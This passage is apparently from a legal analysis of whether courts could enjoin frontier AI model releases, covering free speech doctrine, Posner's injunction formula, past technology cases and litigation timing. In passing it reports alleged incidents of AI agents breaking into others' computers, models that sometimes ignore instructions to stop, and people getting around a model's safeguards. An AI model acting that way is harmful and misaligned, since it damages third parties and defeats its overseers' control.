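But Rozenshtein concedes that a government could not ban the sale of a video game simply because nobody reads its machine code. People have a right to play the game, and they may have a similar right to use a model. He thinks this right rarely protects the publication of weights, because most people use models that run on a company's servers. The argument from users' rights is stronger if a model is available only as a download, or if the order also blocks the hosted version.

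Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, agree that the First Amendment probably protects algorithms but not weights. But they think government limits on open releases, or on access through a developer's interface, would be prior restraints. So a plaintiff who convinced a judge that weights are not speech would still have to address the rights of people who want to use the model.

### What a chatbot writes

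The first prominent ruling on chatbot output came from Florida in May 2025. Megan Garcia had sued Character Technologies after her teenage son became attached to a chatbot playing a *Game of Thrones* character and killed himself. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, Judge Anne Conway said she was "not prepared" to hold that the chatbot's output was speech "at this stage". But she let the company rely on its users' First Amendment right to receive information. She also allowed product liability claims about defects in the app rather than the ideas it expressed.

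Goldman, in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* (2025), called the ruling on output plainly wrong, because speech means stringing words together. He thought the judge should have asked who was speaking. He also objected that nobody can describe a defect in a chatbot app without discussing what the chatbot says. This objection is fair against a claim about a bot that encourages suicide, but weaker against a claim that the app didn't check users' ages or give them a way to report problems.

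Atkinson, Hwang and Morrison (2025) argue the opposite in *Intentionally Unintentional*, saying that models do not intend to communicate anything, so their output isn't speech and users have no free speech right to receive it. But readers learn things from a model's answer whether or not the model meant anything by it, and courts have often protected readers and listeners as well as speakers. *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech* (2024) adds that protecting output as speech would threaten laws meant to prevent catastrophes. That is a reason to want output to be unprotected, but it does not show that the law leaves it unprotected.

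*The Listener's First Amendment* notes that *Garcia* settled in January 2026, so no appeals court reviewed it. The argument continues in other cases, including a suit against OpenAI by the widow of a man killed in the Florida State University shooting. She has told a federal court that the First Amendment does not protect the company from her suit, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*.

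### Rules for running a service

A judge could also leave a model online and tell the company how to run it, for example by making it publish safety test results. Since January 2026, California's Assembly Bill 2013 has similarly required developers to publish a summary of the data used to train any generative AI system they offer to Californians. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued to block the law, arguing that it forced the company to speak and to give up trade secrets.

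On March 4, 2026, in *xAI v. Bonta*, Judge Jesus Bernal denied xAI a preliminary injunction against California's AI training data law. He treated the summaries the law requires as commercial speech because they help customers choose between models, according to extracts in The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026). A state can regulate commercial speech if the rule directly advances a substantial interest and goes no further than necessary. Bernal found a "distinct possibility" that xAI would win, but not a likelihood. xAI had given few specific facts about its own data, according to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026).

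xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit. In its brief in *x.AI LLC v. Bonta*, the Knight Institute, a free speech organization at Columbia University, argued that courts should be lenient toward laws that help people get accurate information about commercial products. xAI also sued Colorado in April over that state's AI law, according to Simpson (2026), in *xAI v. Bonta*.

Bernal's ruling would be of limited use in stopping a release. It concerned a law that required a company to disclose information, and Bernal saw no sign that California was trying to control what xAI's models tell people. xAI also carried the burden of proof because it sought the injunction. In a suit to block a model, the plaintiff would carry that burden, and a "distinct possibility" that the developer's free speech defense would succeed might make a judge hesitate.

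### The developer's argument and the reply

A developer's best argument is that people use language models to read, write and learn, so a judge who blocks a model also blocks all the lawful text it would have produced for them. In *Near*, the state judge had stopped every future issue of a newspaper because of what it had already printed. The nonprofits suing in San Francisco similarly want to block every more capable model, partly because of what earlier models did.

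Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, has urged lawyers to find cases that could establish the creation, distribution and use of frontier AI as protected expression. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Once And Future Fable #5* (2026), doubts that courts would extend protection that far. He also predicts that if courts stopped the government from controlling how people use a model, the government would try to prevent companies from training one.

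The plaintiff's best reply is that the order regulates the model's actions rather than speech. In *Arcara v. Cloud Books* (1986), New York officials wanted to close an adult bookstore as a nuisance because customers were using it for prostitution. The Supreme Court held that the First Amendment did not prevent this, since the illegal conduct had nothing to do with selling books. If an AI agent had broken into a plaintiff's computers, the plaintiff could similarly argue that the break-in had nothing to do with the agent's ability to write essays.

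But New York's highest court then blocked the closure under the state constitution, because officials had not shown that arrests or a narrower injunction would fail. An AI developer could similarly argue for disabling a model's hacking tools and releasing the rest.

The Second Circuit's decision in *Commodity Futures Trading Commission v. Vartuli* (2000) also helps the plaintiff. The defendants had sold a program that told traders when to buy and sell currency futures, and had urged customers to obey it without thinking. The court held that the program, sold for that use, did not produce protected speech. In *Corley*, the Second Circuit said of the case that a programmer's communication with a computer is never protected, while communication with a user may be. This distinction helps the plaintiff more when an agent sends commands to another company's server than when a chatbot explains to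 a person how to attack the server.

### Which orders are most exposed

An order to keep AI agents out of other people's computers is the least vulnerable to a free speech challenge. A judge could enforce it without considering what the model tells its users, and a break-in doesn't become speech just because the agent writes code to carry it out. Orders against misleading advertising, such as those Florida wants, are also fairly safe, because the First Amendment does not protect such advertising.

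An order to block particular answers is riskier because it restricts them based on their content. It might survive if the judge limited it to something like instructions for making a nerve agent. Courts have sometimes refused to protect instructions for committing crimes, including directions for building an explosive device. An order to stop a chatbot from giving bad advice would be far too vague.

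The freeze that the nonprofits want would be much more vulnerable to a free-speech challenge, since it would keep people from using better models for translation or medical research as well as for hacking. A ban on training alone might be more likely to survive, because a model in training has no readers. But the developer could compare that ban to stopping a newspaper from buying paper.

A ban on publishing weights would also be highly vulnerable to a First Amendment challenge, even if Rozenshtein is right that weights themselves are not speech. It would forbid publication outright, usually based on a prediction of harm. Developers tend to publish weights with source code and research papers, which have much stronger protection, so the judge would have to word the order carefully to exclude the code and papers.

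*Corley* helps the plaintiff somewhat, because the court upheld a ban on posting a program that anyone could copy and use at once. But that program, DeCSS, had one main function, unlocking DVDs, while a general-purpose model has thousands of lawful uses. The plaintiffs in both *Corley* and *Progressive* could also cite an act of Congress that forbade the disclosure, which a plaintiff relying on general nuisance law could not do.

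## How would a judge weigh a catastrophe that may never happen?

A small chance of catastrophe would probably not persuade a federal judge to block a model's release. Under *Winter*, irreparable harm must be likely, and nobody can yet show that a particular model will probably kill thousands of people or shut down a country's power grid. But a test based only on likelihood treats a one-in-a-thousand chance of a national disaster the same as a one-in-a-thousand chance of a lost sale. Some judges have tried to weigh the size of a harm together with its probability.

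### Judge Posner's formula

Richard Posner, an appeals judge in Chicago known for applying economics to law, proposed the best-known method. Posner (1986), in *American Hospital Supply Corporation v. Hospital Products Limited*, upheld a preliminary injunction that made a manufacturer of surgical staplers keep its American distributor until trial. He reasoned that a judge who has to decide in a hurry can make two mistakes: refusing an order to a plaintiff who later wins, or granting one to a plaintiff who later loses. The judge should choose whichever course has the lower expected cost, and so should grant the injunction only if:

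P × Hp > (1 − P) × Hd

- P is the probability that the plaintiff will win at trial.
- Hp is the irreparable harm to the plaintiff if the judge refuses the injunction.
- 1 − P is the probability that the defendant will win.
- Hd is the irreparable harm to the defendant if the judge grants the injunction.

The judge also counts harm to outsiders as part of either the plaintiff's harm (Hp) or the defendant's (Hd). If the two totals are equal, the plaintiff needs a better than 50% chance of winning the case to get the injunction.

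P is the chance of winning the lawsuit, not the chance of a catastrophe. A judge could account for the chance of a catastrophe in Hp by multiplying the size of the loss by the probability that it happens before the case ends.

Posner said he was summarizing the usual four-part test, not replacing it. Judge Luther Swygert, dissenting, replied that nobody could put numbers on the quantities in the formula and that Posner had not tried to. He expected lawyers to "dust off their calculators" anyway. Their court, the Seventh Circuit, soon reaffirmed the traditional test, as one of its judges noted in a concurrence in *Ball Memorial Hospital, Inc. v. Mutual Hospital Insurance*. The formula still helps show what a judge would have to believe before blocking a model's release.

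### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. A group with a 20% chance of winning its case asks a judge to block a new model until trial. Without the order, there is a 0.1% chance that the model will cause a $10 trillion loss before the trial ends. Hp is therefore 0.1% of $10 trillion, or $10 billion. Hd is the $2 billion that the delay would cost the developer and that it could never recover.

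The plaintiff's side of the formula is 0.2 × $10 billion, or $2 billion. The developer's side is 0.8 × $2 billion, or $1.6 billion. Posner's formula therefore favors the injunction.

A judge applying *Winter* would refuse the injunction, because neither a 0.1% chance of harm nor a 20% chance of winning is "likely". Under the Ninth Circuit's "serious questions" test, the weak legal claim might be enough, but the harm would still have to be likely. A California state judge can accept a weaker claim when the harm is great, and so has more room to reason as Posner did, though the threat must still be real.

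Small changes to the guesses reverse the formula's result:

| Change to the example | Plaintiff's side | Developer's side | Injunction? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $2.0 billion | $1.6 billion | Yes |
| Chance of disaster is 0.07%, not 0.1% | $1.4 billion | $1.6 billion | No |
| Chance of winning is 15%, not 20% | $1.5 billion | $1.7 billion | No |
| Delay costs $3 billion, not $2 billion | $2.0 billion | $2.4 billion | No |
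| Chance of disaster is 1%, not 0.1% | $20 billion | $1.6 billion | Yes |

No expert could reliably tell a judge whether the chance of disaster was 0.07% or 0.1%, and two honest experts might easily differ by a factor of 100. A judge who thinks a disaster is remote should also lower P, the plaintiff's chance of winning, because the plaintiff in a public nuisance case wins partly by proving that the danger is serious.

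Weighing a harm by its probability is even harder if the feared loss is human extinction. Johnson (2009), in *The Black Hole Case*, a law review article about attempts to stop a particle collider, points out that a harm that large tends to dominate the calculation even when it is extremely improbable. A plaintiff could then block almost anything by imagining a big enough disaster. *Winter* prevents this by requiring that harm be likely, but it also keeps judges from acting on less likely risks that a sensible person would guard against.

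### How courts treated other feared technologies

Courts have occasionally acted to prevent a catastrophe that was unlikely to happen. Johnson relies on *Harris Stanley Coal & Land Co. v. Chesapeake & Ohio Railway Co.*, a 1946 case from eastern Kentucky. A mining company was removing coal pillars that supported the ground near a railroad. The trial judge thought the ground would probably slip but that a slide was unlikely to hit a passing train, and he refused an injunction. The federal appeals court in Cincinnati reversed him, writing, "A court of equity will not gamble with human life, at whatever odds." Taken literally, that rule would also have stopped the trains, since running them always carries some risk to life. A federal judge today would have to follow *Winter* instead, and in any case the railroad had strong evidence that the ground would move.

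Environmental law gave later plaintiffs a way to stop a technology without proving it was dangerous. The National Environmental Policy Act requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of major actions before taking them. In 1983 the National Institutes of Health (NIH) approved an experiment by two University of California scientists, who wanted to spray genetically altered bacteria on potatoes, tomatoes and beans to protect them from frost. It would have been the first NIH-approved release of engineered organisms into the open environment. Three environmental groups and two individuals sued. On May 18, 1984, about a week before the experiment was due to start, a federal judge blocked the experiment and barred the NIH from approving any similar release.

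Wright (1985) upheld the order against the university's experiment in *Foundation on Economic Trends v. Heckler*, writing for the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. He quoted a congressional report that called such releases a "low probability, high consequence risk", but he did not decide how large the risk was. NIH's advisers had approved the experiment 19–0 after the scientists cut the number of sites from six to one, but the record contained only one sentence about whether the bacteria might spread, taken almost word for word from the scientists' application. Wright treated the lack of a proper study as an irreparable injury in itself.

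The university argued that the environmental law bound only federal agencies. Wright answered that the university could not lawfully run the experiment without valid NIH approval, so a court could stop the university too. But he lifted the ban on NIH approving other releases, because the agency might still study each one properly. Judge George MacKinnon agreed with the result but complained that the plaintiffs had delayed a vital experiment after failing to object while NIH was considering it. He warned that crippling genetic engineering with such lawsuits would be a "national catastrophe".

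The plaintiffs had obtained a study but not a permanent ban. In 1985 the same foundation challenged an Environmental Protection Agency permit for a company to test altered bacteria. In March 1986 the judge held that the permit complied with federal pesticide law, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's summary of *Foundation on Economic Trends v. Thomas* (1986).

A group suing an AI developer could not easily copy the 1984 case, because developers do not need federal approval to release a model. The Supreme Court has also made such injunctions harder to get. In 2007 a federal judge in San Francisco banned the planting of Roundup Ready alfalfa, which Monsanto had engineered to survive a weedkiller, because the Department of Agriculture had approved the crop without a full environmental study. Farmers feared that the engineered genes would spread to ordinary alfalfa. The government did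 not appeal the finding that it had broken the law (Dorsey & Whitney, 2010), so the Supreme Court considered only the remedy.

The Court threw out the planting ban by 7–1 on June 21, 2010, according to SCOTUSblog's *Monsanto Company v. Geertson Seed Farms*. The Burrill Report noted that the trial judge should not have ruled out a limited approval that might have let some farmers plant the crop under restrictions. Crowell & Moring's *Supreme Court Determines No Presumption for Injunctive Relief in Environmental Cases* (2010) adds that the Court stressed that an injunction is an extraordinary remedy even for environmental injuries. A plaintiff can no longer rely on a missing study alone to justify an injunction.

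Farmers still could not start planting right away, because the trial judge had also set aside the department's approval of the crop, and nobody had appealed that part of the decision. The Supreme Court considered this less drastic remedy a reason not to add an injunction. A judge in an AI case would have no approval to set aside, so the plaintiff could at least argue that only an injunction would help.

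The case that came closest to a lawsuit over the end of the world concerned the Large Hadron Collider, a 27-kilometer particle accelerator on the French-Swiss border. Walter Wagner, a retired nuclear safety officer, and Luis Sancho, a Spanish journalist, sued in Hawaii in March 2008 to stop it. They claimed its collisions might create a tiny black hole that would swallow the Earth, or start one of two other runaway reactions. They sued the US agencies that had helped pay for the collider and CERN, the European organization that ran it. CERN's safety review had found no basis for concern.

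Gillmor (2008) dismissed *Sancho v. U.S. Department of Energy*, a lawsuit over the Large Hadron Collider, on September 26 without deciding whether the collider was safe. The United States had contributed $531 million, less than 10% of the construction cost, and had no vote on CERN's council. The collider was therefore not a "major Federal action" that required an environmental study, and the judge had no other basis for hearing the case. The Ninth Circuit upheld the dismissal in 2010 because the plaintiffs had not shown a "credible threat of harm" (Zyga 2010, *LHC lawsuit case dismissed by US court*).

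Most leading AI developers are American companies, so a plaintiff would more easily find a court with jurisdiction over them. But the plaintiff would still have to show a credible threat, and none of these three cases settled what evidence a judge should accept when the science is in dispute.

### How a judge could handle disputed science

Johnson, a law professor who studied the dispute over the collider's safety, argued that a judge could not check the physics. Johnson spent far longer on it than a judge could and still could not say which side was right, whereas a preliminary injunction hearing might take place ten days after the defendant learns of the request. The judge also could not simply trust the experts, since every physicist had either a career to protect or a reason to fear the black hole.

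He proposed that judges look at how the scientists reached their conclusions. A judge could examine whether the theory might be defective, whether the work was careless, whether the scientists were credulous or neglected a problem, and whether they were swayed by bias or outside influence. Judge Wright had done something similar in the bacteria case. He didn't need to know much biology to see that NIH had copied its one sentence on the spread of the bacteria from the people it was supposed to be checking.

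These questions would work fairly well for an AI model. A judge could ask who tested it, whether the testers owned shares in the company, how long they had to test it, and whether managers overruled anyone who wanted to delay the release. Bad answers would give the judge a reason to distrust the company's assurance that the model was safe, though they would not prove that it was dangerous.

An AI case would differ from the collider case in two ways that help the plaintiff. First, CERN's scientists said there was no danger, while the heads of several AI companies say their technology could end in disaster. Second, nobody could examine a black hole before the collider made one, but experts, including any appointed by a federal judge, could test a finished model before its release. A few days of testing might still miss an ability that millions of users would discover later.

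### What evidence could an AI plaintiff offer now?

Documented incidents are probably the best evidence for a plaintiff who has to show likely harm. The Irreplaceable Education Fund alleges that hundreds of OpenAI's agents took part in the July break-in, and that several companies were later investigating thousands of similar incidents. If the plaintiffs can prove this, another break-in may well be likely. So a plaintiff in federal court might do better to prove a likely, moderate harm than to predict an unlikely catastrophe. The judge would then probably grant a more moderate order, such as one requiring better containment.

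The developer would answer that the incidents involved earlier models and that it has since fixed the problem. The plaintiff would have to connect the old failures to the new model, for example by showing that the company still runs agents with the same internet access.

Developers often publish a safety report when they release a major model, describing tests of that model. A report might show that the model can find unknown flaws in widely used software, or that it sometimes ignores instructions to stop. That is much better evidence than a general warning. But the company chooses the tests and writes the report, which usually also describes safeguards meant to contain the danger. The report may also appear only on the day of the release, so a plaintiff who sues earlier would have to ask the judge to order the company to hand over its internal test results quickly.

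Warnings from executives are the easiest evidence to find. The Irreplaceable Education Fund quotes Elon Musk's 2014 comparison of AI development to "summoning the demon" and a Google DeepMind paper's warning that human-level AI could plausibly arrive by 2030 and cause harms that "permanently destroy humanity". The paper concerned systems that did not yet exist, but the judge has to decide whether one model will cause harm in the months before a trial, and whether an order would prevent it.

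Dario Amodei's estimate of a 25% chance that AI's future will go "really, really badly" has the same weakness. Suppose, for illustration, that his figure covers the next 20 years, five companies each release four models a year, and every model is equally risky. That spreads the 25% over 400 models, or about 0.06% each. A judge who used that figure in the worked example would refuse the injunction under Posner's formula. If the estimate covered only ten years, the risk would be about 0.13% per model and the judge would grant it. But later models may be far more dangerous than today's, so even a correct estimate for the whole field would not show a judge which model to stop.

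Anthropic told investors that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic incident. That statement helps prove that the harm would be irreparable, but not that it is likely. Posner explained that a loss can be irreparable because the defendant would be unable to pay for it. The stapler manufacturer was insolvent, so its distributor could not rely on winning damages later. Likewise, if an AI disaster would cost more than the developer and its insurers could pay, damages would not be an adequate remedy.

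### How an order could hurt users and competitors

A judge also has to consider people outside the case. Doctors, programmers and researchers might lose months of access to a better tool, and a hospital might want the new model to find weaknesses in its computers before criminals do. Small companies might have built products that depend on the release. But most of these users could keep using existing models, so the judge should count only the improvement they would miss.

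The developer would have to prove these losses. In the stapler case, the manufacturer argued that the injunction would hurt hospitals by leaving them with two competing suppliers instead of three. Posner agreed that such effects counted but found that the manufacturer had not produced the evidence.

An order against one developer could let competitors take its customers while its release was on hold. It might also do little for safety. If competitors' models would cause half of the expected losses in the worked example anyway, the order would prevent only the other half. The plaintiff's side of the formula would fall from $2 billion to $1 billion, and the injunction would no longer be justified. Suing all the leading companies together, as the nonprofits have done in San Francisco, partly answers this objection but multiplies the losses if the order is a mistake.

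### How large should the bond be?

The judge in the stapler case set the bond at $5 million because the distributor had cancelled or not paid for goods worth about that much. In federal court, a wrongly restrained company must still prove its losses, and it usually cannot recover more than the bond from the plaintiff.

In the worked example, full protection would require a $2 billion bond, which no advocacy group could provide. Even if a bonding company charged only 1%, the fee would be $20 million, and the company would probably want collateral for the rest. A shorter order would need a smaller bond. If a year's delay cost the developer $2 billion, a two-week temporary restraining order (TRO) would cost it about $77 million.

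Federal judges have discretion over the amount of the bond, and some have required little or nothing from environmental groups suing in the public interest. California law requires private plaintiffs to post a bond for a preliminary injunction, with the amount based on the damages the defendant might suffer. The nonprofits in San Francisco would therefore need either a low estimate of those damages or a donor willing to risk a lot of money.

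Reducing the bond also weakens the plaintiff's argument for an injunction. Posner counted only irreparable harm to the defendant, and a bond makes some of that harm reparable. With a $2 billion bond, the developer in the example could recover most of its losses if it won, so Hd would be small. Without a bond, Hd would be the full $2 billion. Judge Robart could waive the bond in 2017 without this difficulty, because suspending the travel ban did not cost the government any sales.

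## How quickly could a court act compared with a model's release?

A court can block an action within days of a lawsuit, but a developer can announce a hosted model and open it to the public on the same day. A plaintiff who waits for the announcement will usually be too late to stop the release and can only ask the judge to order the model withdrawn. Suing earlier may leave the plaintiff with little evidence and no definite release to challenge.

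### How long courts have taken

The table shows the number of days since each lawsuit was filed. In the gun files case, Washington and other states sued to stop the company Defense Distributed from publishing files for 3D-printing guns, which the State Department had agreed in 2018 to allow. Anthropic filed two suits on the same day in 2026, after the Defense Department (which the Trump administration calls the Department of War) labelled it a risk to the military's supply chain. One suit went straight to an appeals court, as a procurement law allows.

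| Case | Filed | First ruling on emergency relief | Days | First appellate ruling after briefing | Days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gun files | July 30, 2018 | TRO, July 31 | 1 | None on the TRO | – |
| 2017 travel ban | January 30, 2017 | TRO, February 3 | 4 | Stay refused, February 9 | 10 |
| *Doe v. OpenAI* | April 9, 2026 | TRO, April 13 | 4 | None reported | – |
| Anthropic's suit in San Francisco | March 9, 2026 | Preliminary injunction, March 26 | 17 | None on the injunction by October | – |
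| Anthropic's suit in Washington, D.C. | March 9, 2026 | Stay refused, April 8 | 30 | The same ruling | 30 |
| *Florida v. OpenAI* | June 1, 2026 | None by mid-November | About 165 so far | – | – |
| Nonprofits' suit | November 12, 2026 | None by November 13 | 1 so far | – | – |

The appeals court took 200 days to decide the Washington case in full. The San Francisco dates come from the docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War*, and the Washington dates come from its companion entry, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

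Florida's 165 days overstate the court's delay, because the state did not ask for a temporary injunction until September 28, 119 days after it sued. Digital Policy Alert (2026), which tracks technology regulation, lists the motion as still under deliberation. By mid-November the judge had still had it for about 46 days, longer than any other court in the table needed for its first ruling. The nonprofits could also wait a long time, because a complaint that asks for an injunction does not get priority unless the plaintiff files a separate motion for a TRO or a preliminary injunction.

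An order may also take effect after the day it is issued. Judge Rita Lin put Anthropic's injunction on hold for seven days to give the government time to appeal, and it appealed on the last day, April 2. Judge Robart had refused a similar delay in 2017.

### Why some cases moved faster

In the gun files case, the State Department's agreement allowed Defense Distributed to publish from August 1, so Judge Robert Lasnik had until July 31 to rule before that permission took effect. He had the written agreement to read, and he only needed to keep the existing export rules in force. Even so, the states were not completely protected, because the company had begun posting files on July 27.

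Doe asked for a narrow order. Her lawyers applied for it on a Friday and had it on the Monday, and they said afterwards that the judge had needed less than one business day, according to Bloomberg Government. OpenAI had suspended the man's account the day before she sued, so Judge Kahn was ordering the company to continue what it was already doing. In February 2026, a federal judge issued another narrow order, barring OpenAI from using the name "cameo" for features of its Sora video generator, as Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Blocked From Using ‘Cameo’ Name in Sora Trademark Lawsuit* (2026) reported. OpenAI could comply with that order by choosing another name.

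Anthropic's request was much broader, but the company filed its motion with 27 exhibits and sworn declarations from six people. Many of the key events had also happened in public, including the defense secretary's directive against the company. Judge Lin held a conference with the lawyers the day after the filing, and outside groups supporting Anthropic had until March 13 to submit their arguments, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order re Amicus Curiae Briefs* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Wins Court Order Pausing Trump Ban on AI Tool* (2026) reports that she heard argument the same week she ruled.

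Someone suing to stop a model's release would have few of these advantages. The developer holds the test results and chooses the release date, and the two sides would disagree about how dangerous the model is. A preliminary injunction against a release would therefore probably take longer than seventeen days. A temporary restraining order could come sooner, but only if the plaintiff already had enough evidence when filing the request.

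### How much warning the public gets

Developers often announce a release date only shortly beforehand. In August 2025 OpenAI announced the GPT-5 launch event one day ahead, then began releasing the model to both free and paying users. ChatGPT had about 700 million weekly users at the time. Even the fastest court in the table would have had to rule on launch day.

Anthropic gave much more warning about its Mythos models, though not all of it was deliberate. Forrest (2026), in *When Models Are so Capable They Can’t Be Released*, sets out the sequence:

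- At the end of March 2026, an article in *Fortune* revealed that the models existed.
- On April 7, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. About a week later it said it would withhold the model from the public because it was so good at finding security flaws in software.
- Anthropic gave access to about 20 organizations, and later to 150, so that they could protect important computer systems.
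- On June 9, it released a modified version with extra safeguards, Claude Fable 5, to the public. Selected organizations got another version, Claude Mythos 5.
- On June 12, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals from both. The company could not easily tell who was foreign, so it suspended access for everyone.

The public therefore knew about Mythos for at least 63 days before anything based on it was generally released. That was long enough to win a preliminary injunction at the pace of Anthropic's own suit. But for most of that time Anthropic was holding the model back, and the version it released had safeguards that Mythos Preview lacked. A plaintiff who sued in April would have been challenging a model that the company had said it would not release.

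A lawsuit filed in June would have been too slow. If someone had sued on June 9 and the court had moved as fast as in *Doe*, the order would have come on June 13, the day after the Commerce Department acted. At the pace of Anthropic's San Francisco suit, it would have come on June 26. The department didn't have to persuade a judge first, and it may have had better information. Forrest cites news reports that officials and a company using the models had found a way around some of the safeguards. An outside plaintiff probably couldn't have known that before the release.

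### Suing too early or too late

Federal courts will not hear a dispute that is unripe, meaning it depends on future events that may never happen. A developer that has not announced a release can say that it has not decided whether to release the model or is still adding safeguards, and, as Mythos shows, this can be true. California's Unfair Competition Law also covers planned practices, but the plaintiff must still show what the company plans to do.

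The evidence is also hardest to get at this stage. Discovery comes only after the complaint and usually takes months. A judge can speed it up for an emergency motion but will want some reason to think the documents matter, and outsiders may have only rumors.

After the release, a plaintiff has better evidence but a harder order to win. Anyone can test the model, and the developer may have published a safety report. But the plaintiff is now asking the court to make the company withdraw something people are using, and the Ninth Circuit is especially reluctant to order a party to take action before trial. In *Garcia v. Google* (2015), an actress wanted a film removed from YouTube, and the court held that she had to show that the law and facts clearly favored her, not just that she was likely to win. A plaintiff could reply that withdrawing a model only restores the situation that existed before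 the dispute. That argument is good on the first day but weakens as customers come to depend on the model.

Waiting also makes a request look less urgent. OpenAI could tell the Florida judge that a state facing a real emergency would not have waited 119 days. Florida could fairly answer that the break-in at Hugging Face happened in July, after the state sued, and that the case was in federal court for part of the summer.

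A suit over a public release at least has a date to work from. A developer that uses a model only inside the company may never announce anything. The AI-led research that the nonprofits want to stop can happen entirely on a company's own computers, so the nonprofits might learn that it had started only from an employee, a leak or an accident.

### The White House's secret review

The federal government now sees many models before the public does. By May 2026, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI had agreed to let the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation test unreleased models. The center had completed more than 40 assessments, according to SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews* (2026).

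On June 2, President Trump ordered officials to create a further review for the most capable models. The review is voluntary, and the order requires no license or clearance (Mitchell, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*, 2026). It gives the government up to 30 days with a model before the developer releases it to other "trusted partners". A May draft had allowed up to 90 days, and some industry officials had wanted 14, according to the lobbying firm BGR (2026). In *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (2026), the law firm Skadden advised developers to consider allowing for the 30 days in their release schedules.

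Thirty days would be enough for a court to hold a hearing if the plaintiff knew the review had begun. But the White House has kept the details secret. It says it finalized the framework on August 1, and it showed the framework to AI companies in Washington on August 4 (Forlini, 2026). Fortune (2026) reported that the companies at the meeting agreed to it, but that the public did not know which models it covered or who the trusted partners were. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, using tests that may be classified. The framework was still unpublished on September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

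Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, sued four federal offices on September 1 for records about the framework and asked for a preliminary injunction. In *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026), the group argues that the executive branch is in effect choosing which companies can release their products. If the records supported that claim, a plaintiff might be able to challenge the Commerce Department's part in a decision, much as the states challenged an official policy in 2017. A plaintiff could not bring that challenge if the review really is voluntary.

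For now, the review mainly helps the government, which could ask a developer to wait or sue the developer before the release. The review does less for open-weight models, where early action matters most. Protect Democracy says the framework covers models whose developers do not release their code.

### Notice laws and whistleblowers

California's 2025 law on frontier models requires developers to publish a report about a new model before or when they release it, so a developer can comply without giving advance notice. Nolan (2026) reports that in February 2026 a watchdog group accused OpenAI of breaking the law with GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model the company had released the week before. OpenAI said it was confident that it had complied. The accusation came too late to delay the release.

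The law does more about internal use. The largest developers must regularly send summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models they use internally to the state's Office of Emergency Services. State officials could learn of a danger from these summaries, but a nonprofit could not, because they are exempt from public records requests.

In the European Union, a developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass a set threshold of computing power, so the notice can come while the model is still in training. An American court could not enforce this rule, but if the Commission disclosed that a large model was coming, an American plaintiff could use that information.

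An employee could give a plaintiff better evidence than any of these notices. California protects safety staff at frontier developers from retaliation if they tell the state's attorney general or federal authorities about a specific and substantial danger. The protection does not cover someone who gives confidential documents to an advocacy group. This gives an attorney general another advantage, since they could receive a warning from inside the company and go to court before the release.

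A plaintiff with a case already under way could also ask the judge to make the developer give notice, for example ten days before it releases a more capable model. Judges have similarly ordered officials in deportation cases to give notice before they move a detainee. Notice would burden the developer far less than a freeze, and it would give the judge a particular model and release date to consider.

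### What slows a case down

Expert evidence would take time to prepare. The plaintiff's experts would need access to the model, and the developer would want strict limits on what they could copy or reveal. The developer's own experts would then respond. A judge could shorten this process by relying on tests the developer or the government had already done, if either was willing or could be made to hand over the results.

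Defendants can gain weeks by moving a case to federal court, even if a judge later sends it back. *Florida Says Negligence Suit Belongs In State Court And OpenAI Knows It* (Mealey's, 2026) reports that Florida, in asking for its case back, called OpenAI's arguments "frivolous," "preposterous" and an attempt to delay. The federal judge agreed that the court had no jurisdiction, but the decision took about two months, according to *Judge Sends Florida's Suit Against OpenAI Back To State Court* (Mealey's, September 10, 2026). A developer could release a model and replace it with a better one in that time. The companies in the nonprofits' suit might therefore find moving the case worthwhile even if they would lose the argument over jurisdiction.

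The Supreme Court held in *Granny Goose Foods v. Teamsters* (1974) that a state court's TRO stays in force after the case is removed to federal court, but one issued without notice lasts no longer than the federal time limit, counted from the day of removal. A plaintiff in state court therefore has good reason to ask for a TRO at once, before the defendant can remove the case.

Emergency appeals also take time. In 2017 the delay helped the states, because they had won the first ruling. It hurt Anthropic in Washington, D.C., where the court took 28 days to deny its emergency motion and the Defense Department's designation stayed in force throughout. A plaintiff who failed to stop a release and then appealed could expect the model to be in use for at least that long.

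## What would an order achieve when the product is software?

An order against a hosted model could work even weeks after launch, because the developer can cut off access and restore it later. But the developer can also alter the model and release it again, so much depends on how the judge words the order. An order against an open-weight model achieves much less once people have downloaded the files.

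### Why a hosted model is easier to stop for a while

A hosted model does not degrade while it is switched off. The developer keeps the weights and can turn the model back on within hours if it wins the case, so a mistaken order would do less harm.

Users can often return to an earlier version in the meantime, much as officials returned to the old visa rules in February 2017. Companies routinely make similar switches. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, the new model replaced GPT-4o and several others as ChatGPT's default. Apple then switched the ChatGPT requests from Siri and its writing tools to the new model, according to 9to5Mac. A court could order a switch back to an earlier model.

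Switching back to the older version would be harder if the developer no longer ran it, or if customers had rebuilt their products around the new one. A judge could give those customers a few weeks to adjust, or exempt a hospital that uses the model to protect its computers. But each exemption would keep the model running, which matters if the plaintiff fears that the model itself will get out of control.

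A long delay would still be expensive for the developer. OpenAI followed GPT-5 with GPT-5.1 that November and GPT-5.2 in December, so a developer that won its case after a year might get back a model that few people still wanted. Rollback therefore keeps the developer's losses fairly small under a two-week temporary restraining order (TRO), but does less to reduce them under a preliminary injunction that lasts until trial.

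Cutting off access also doesn't undo what people have already done with a model. They still have the programs it wrote and know about the security flaws it found, and some may have used its answers to train their own models.

### What happens if the developer withdraws the model first

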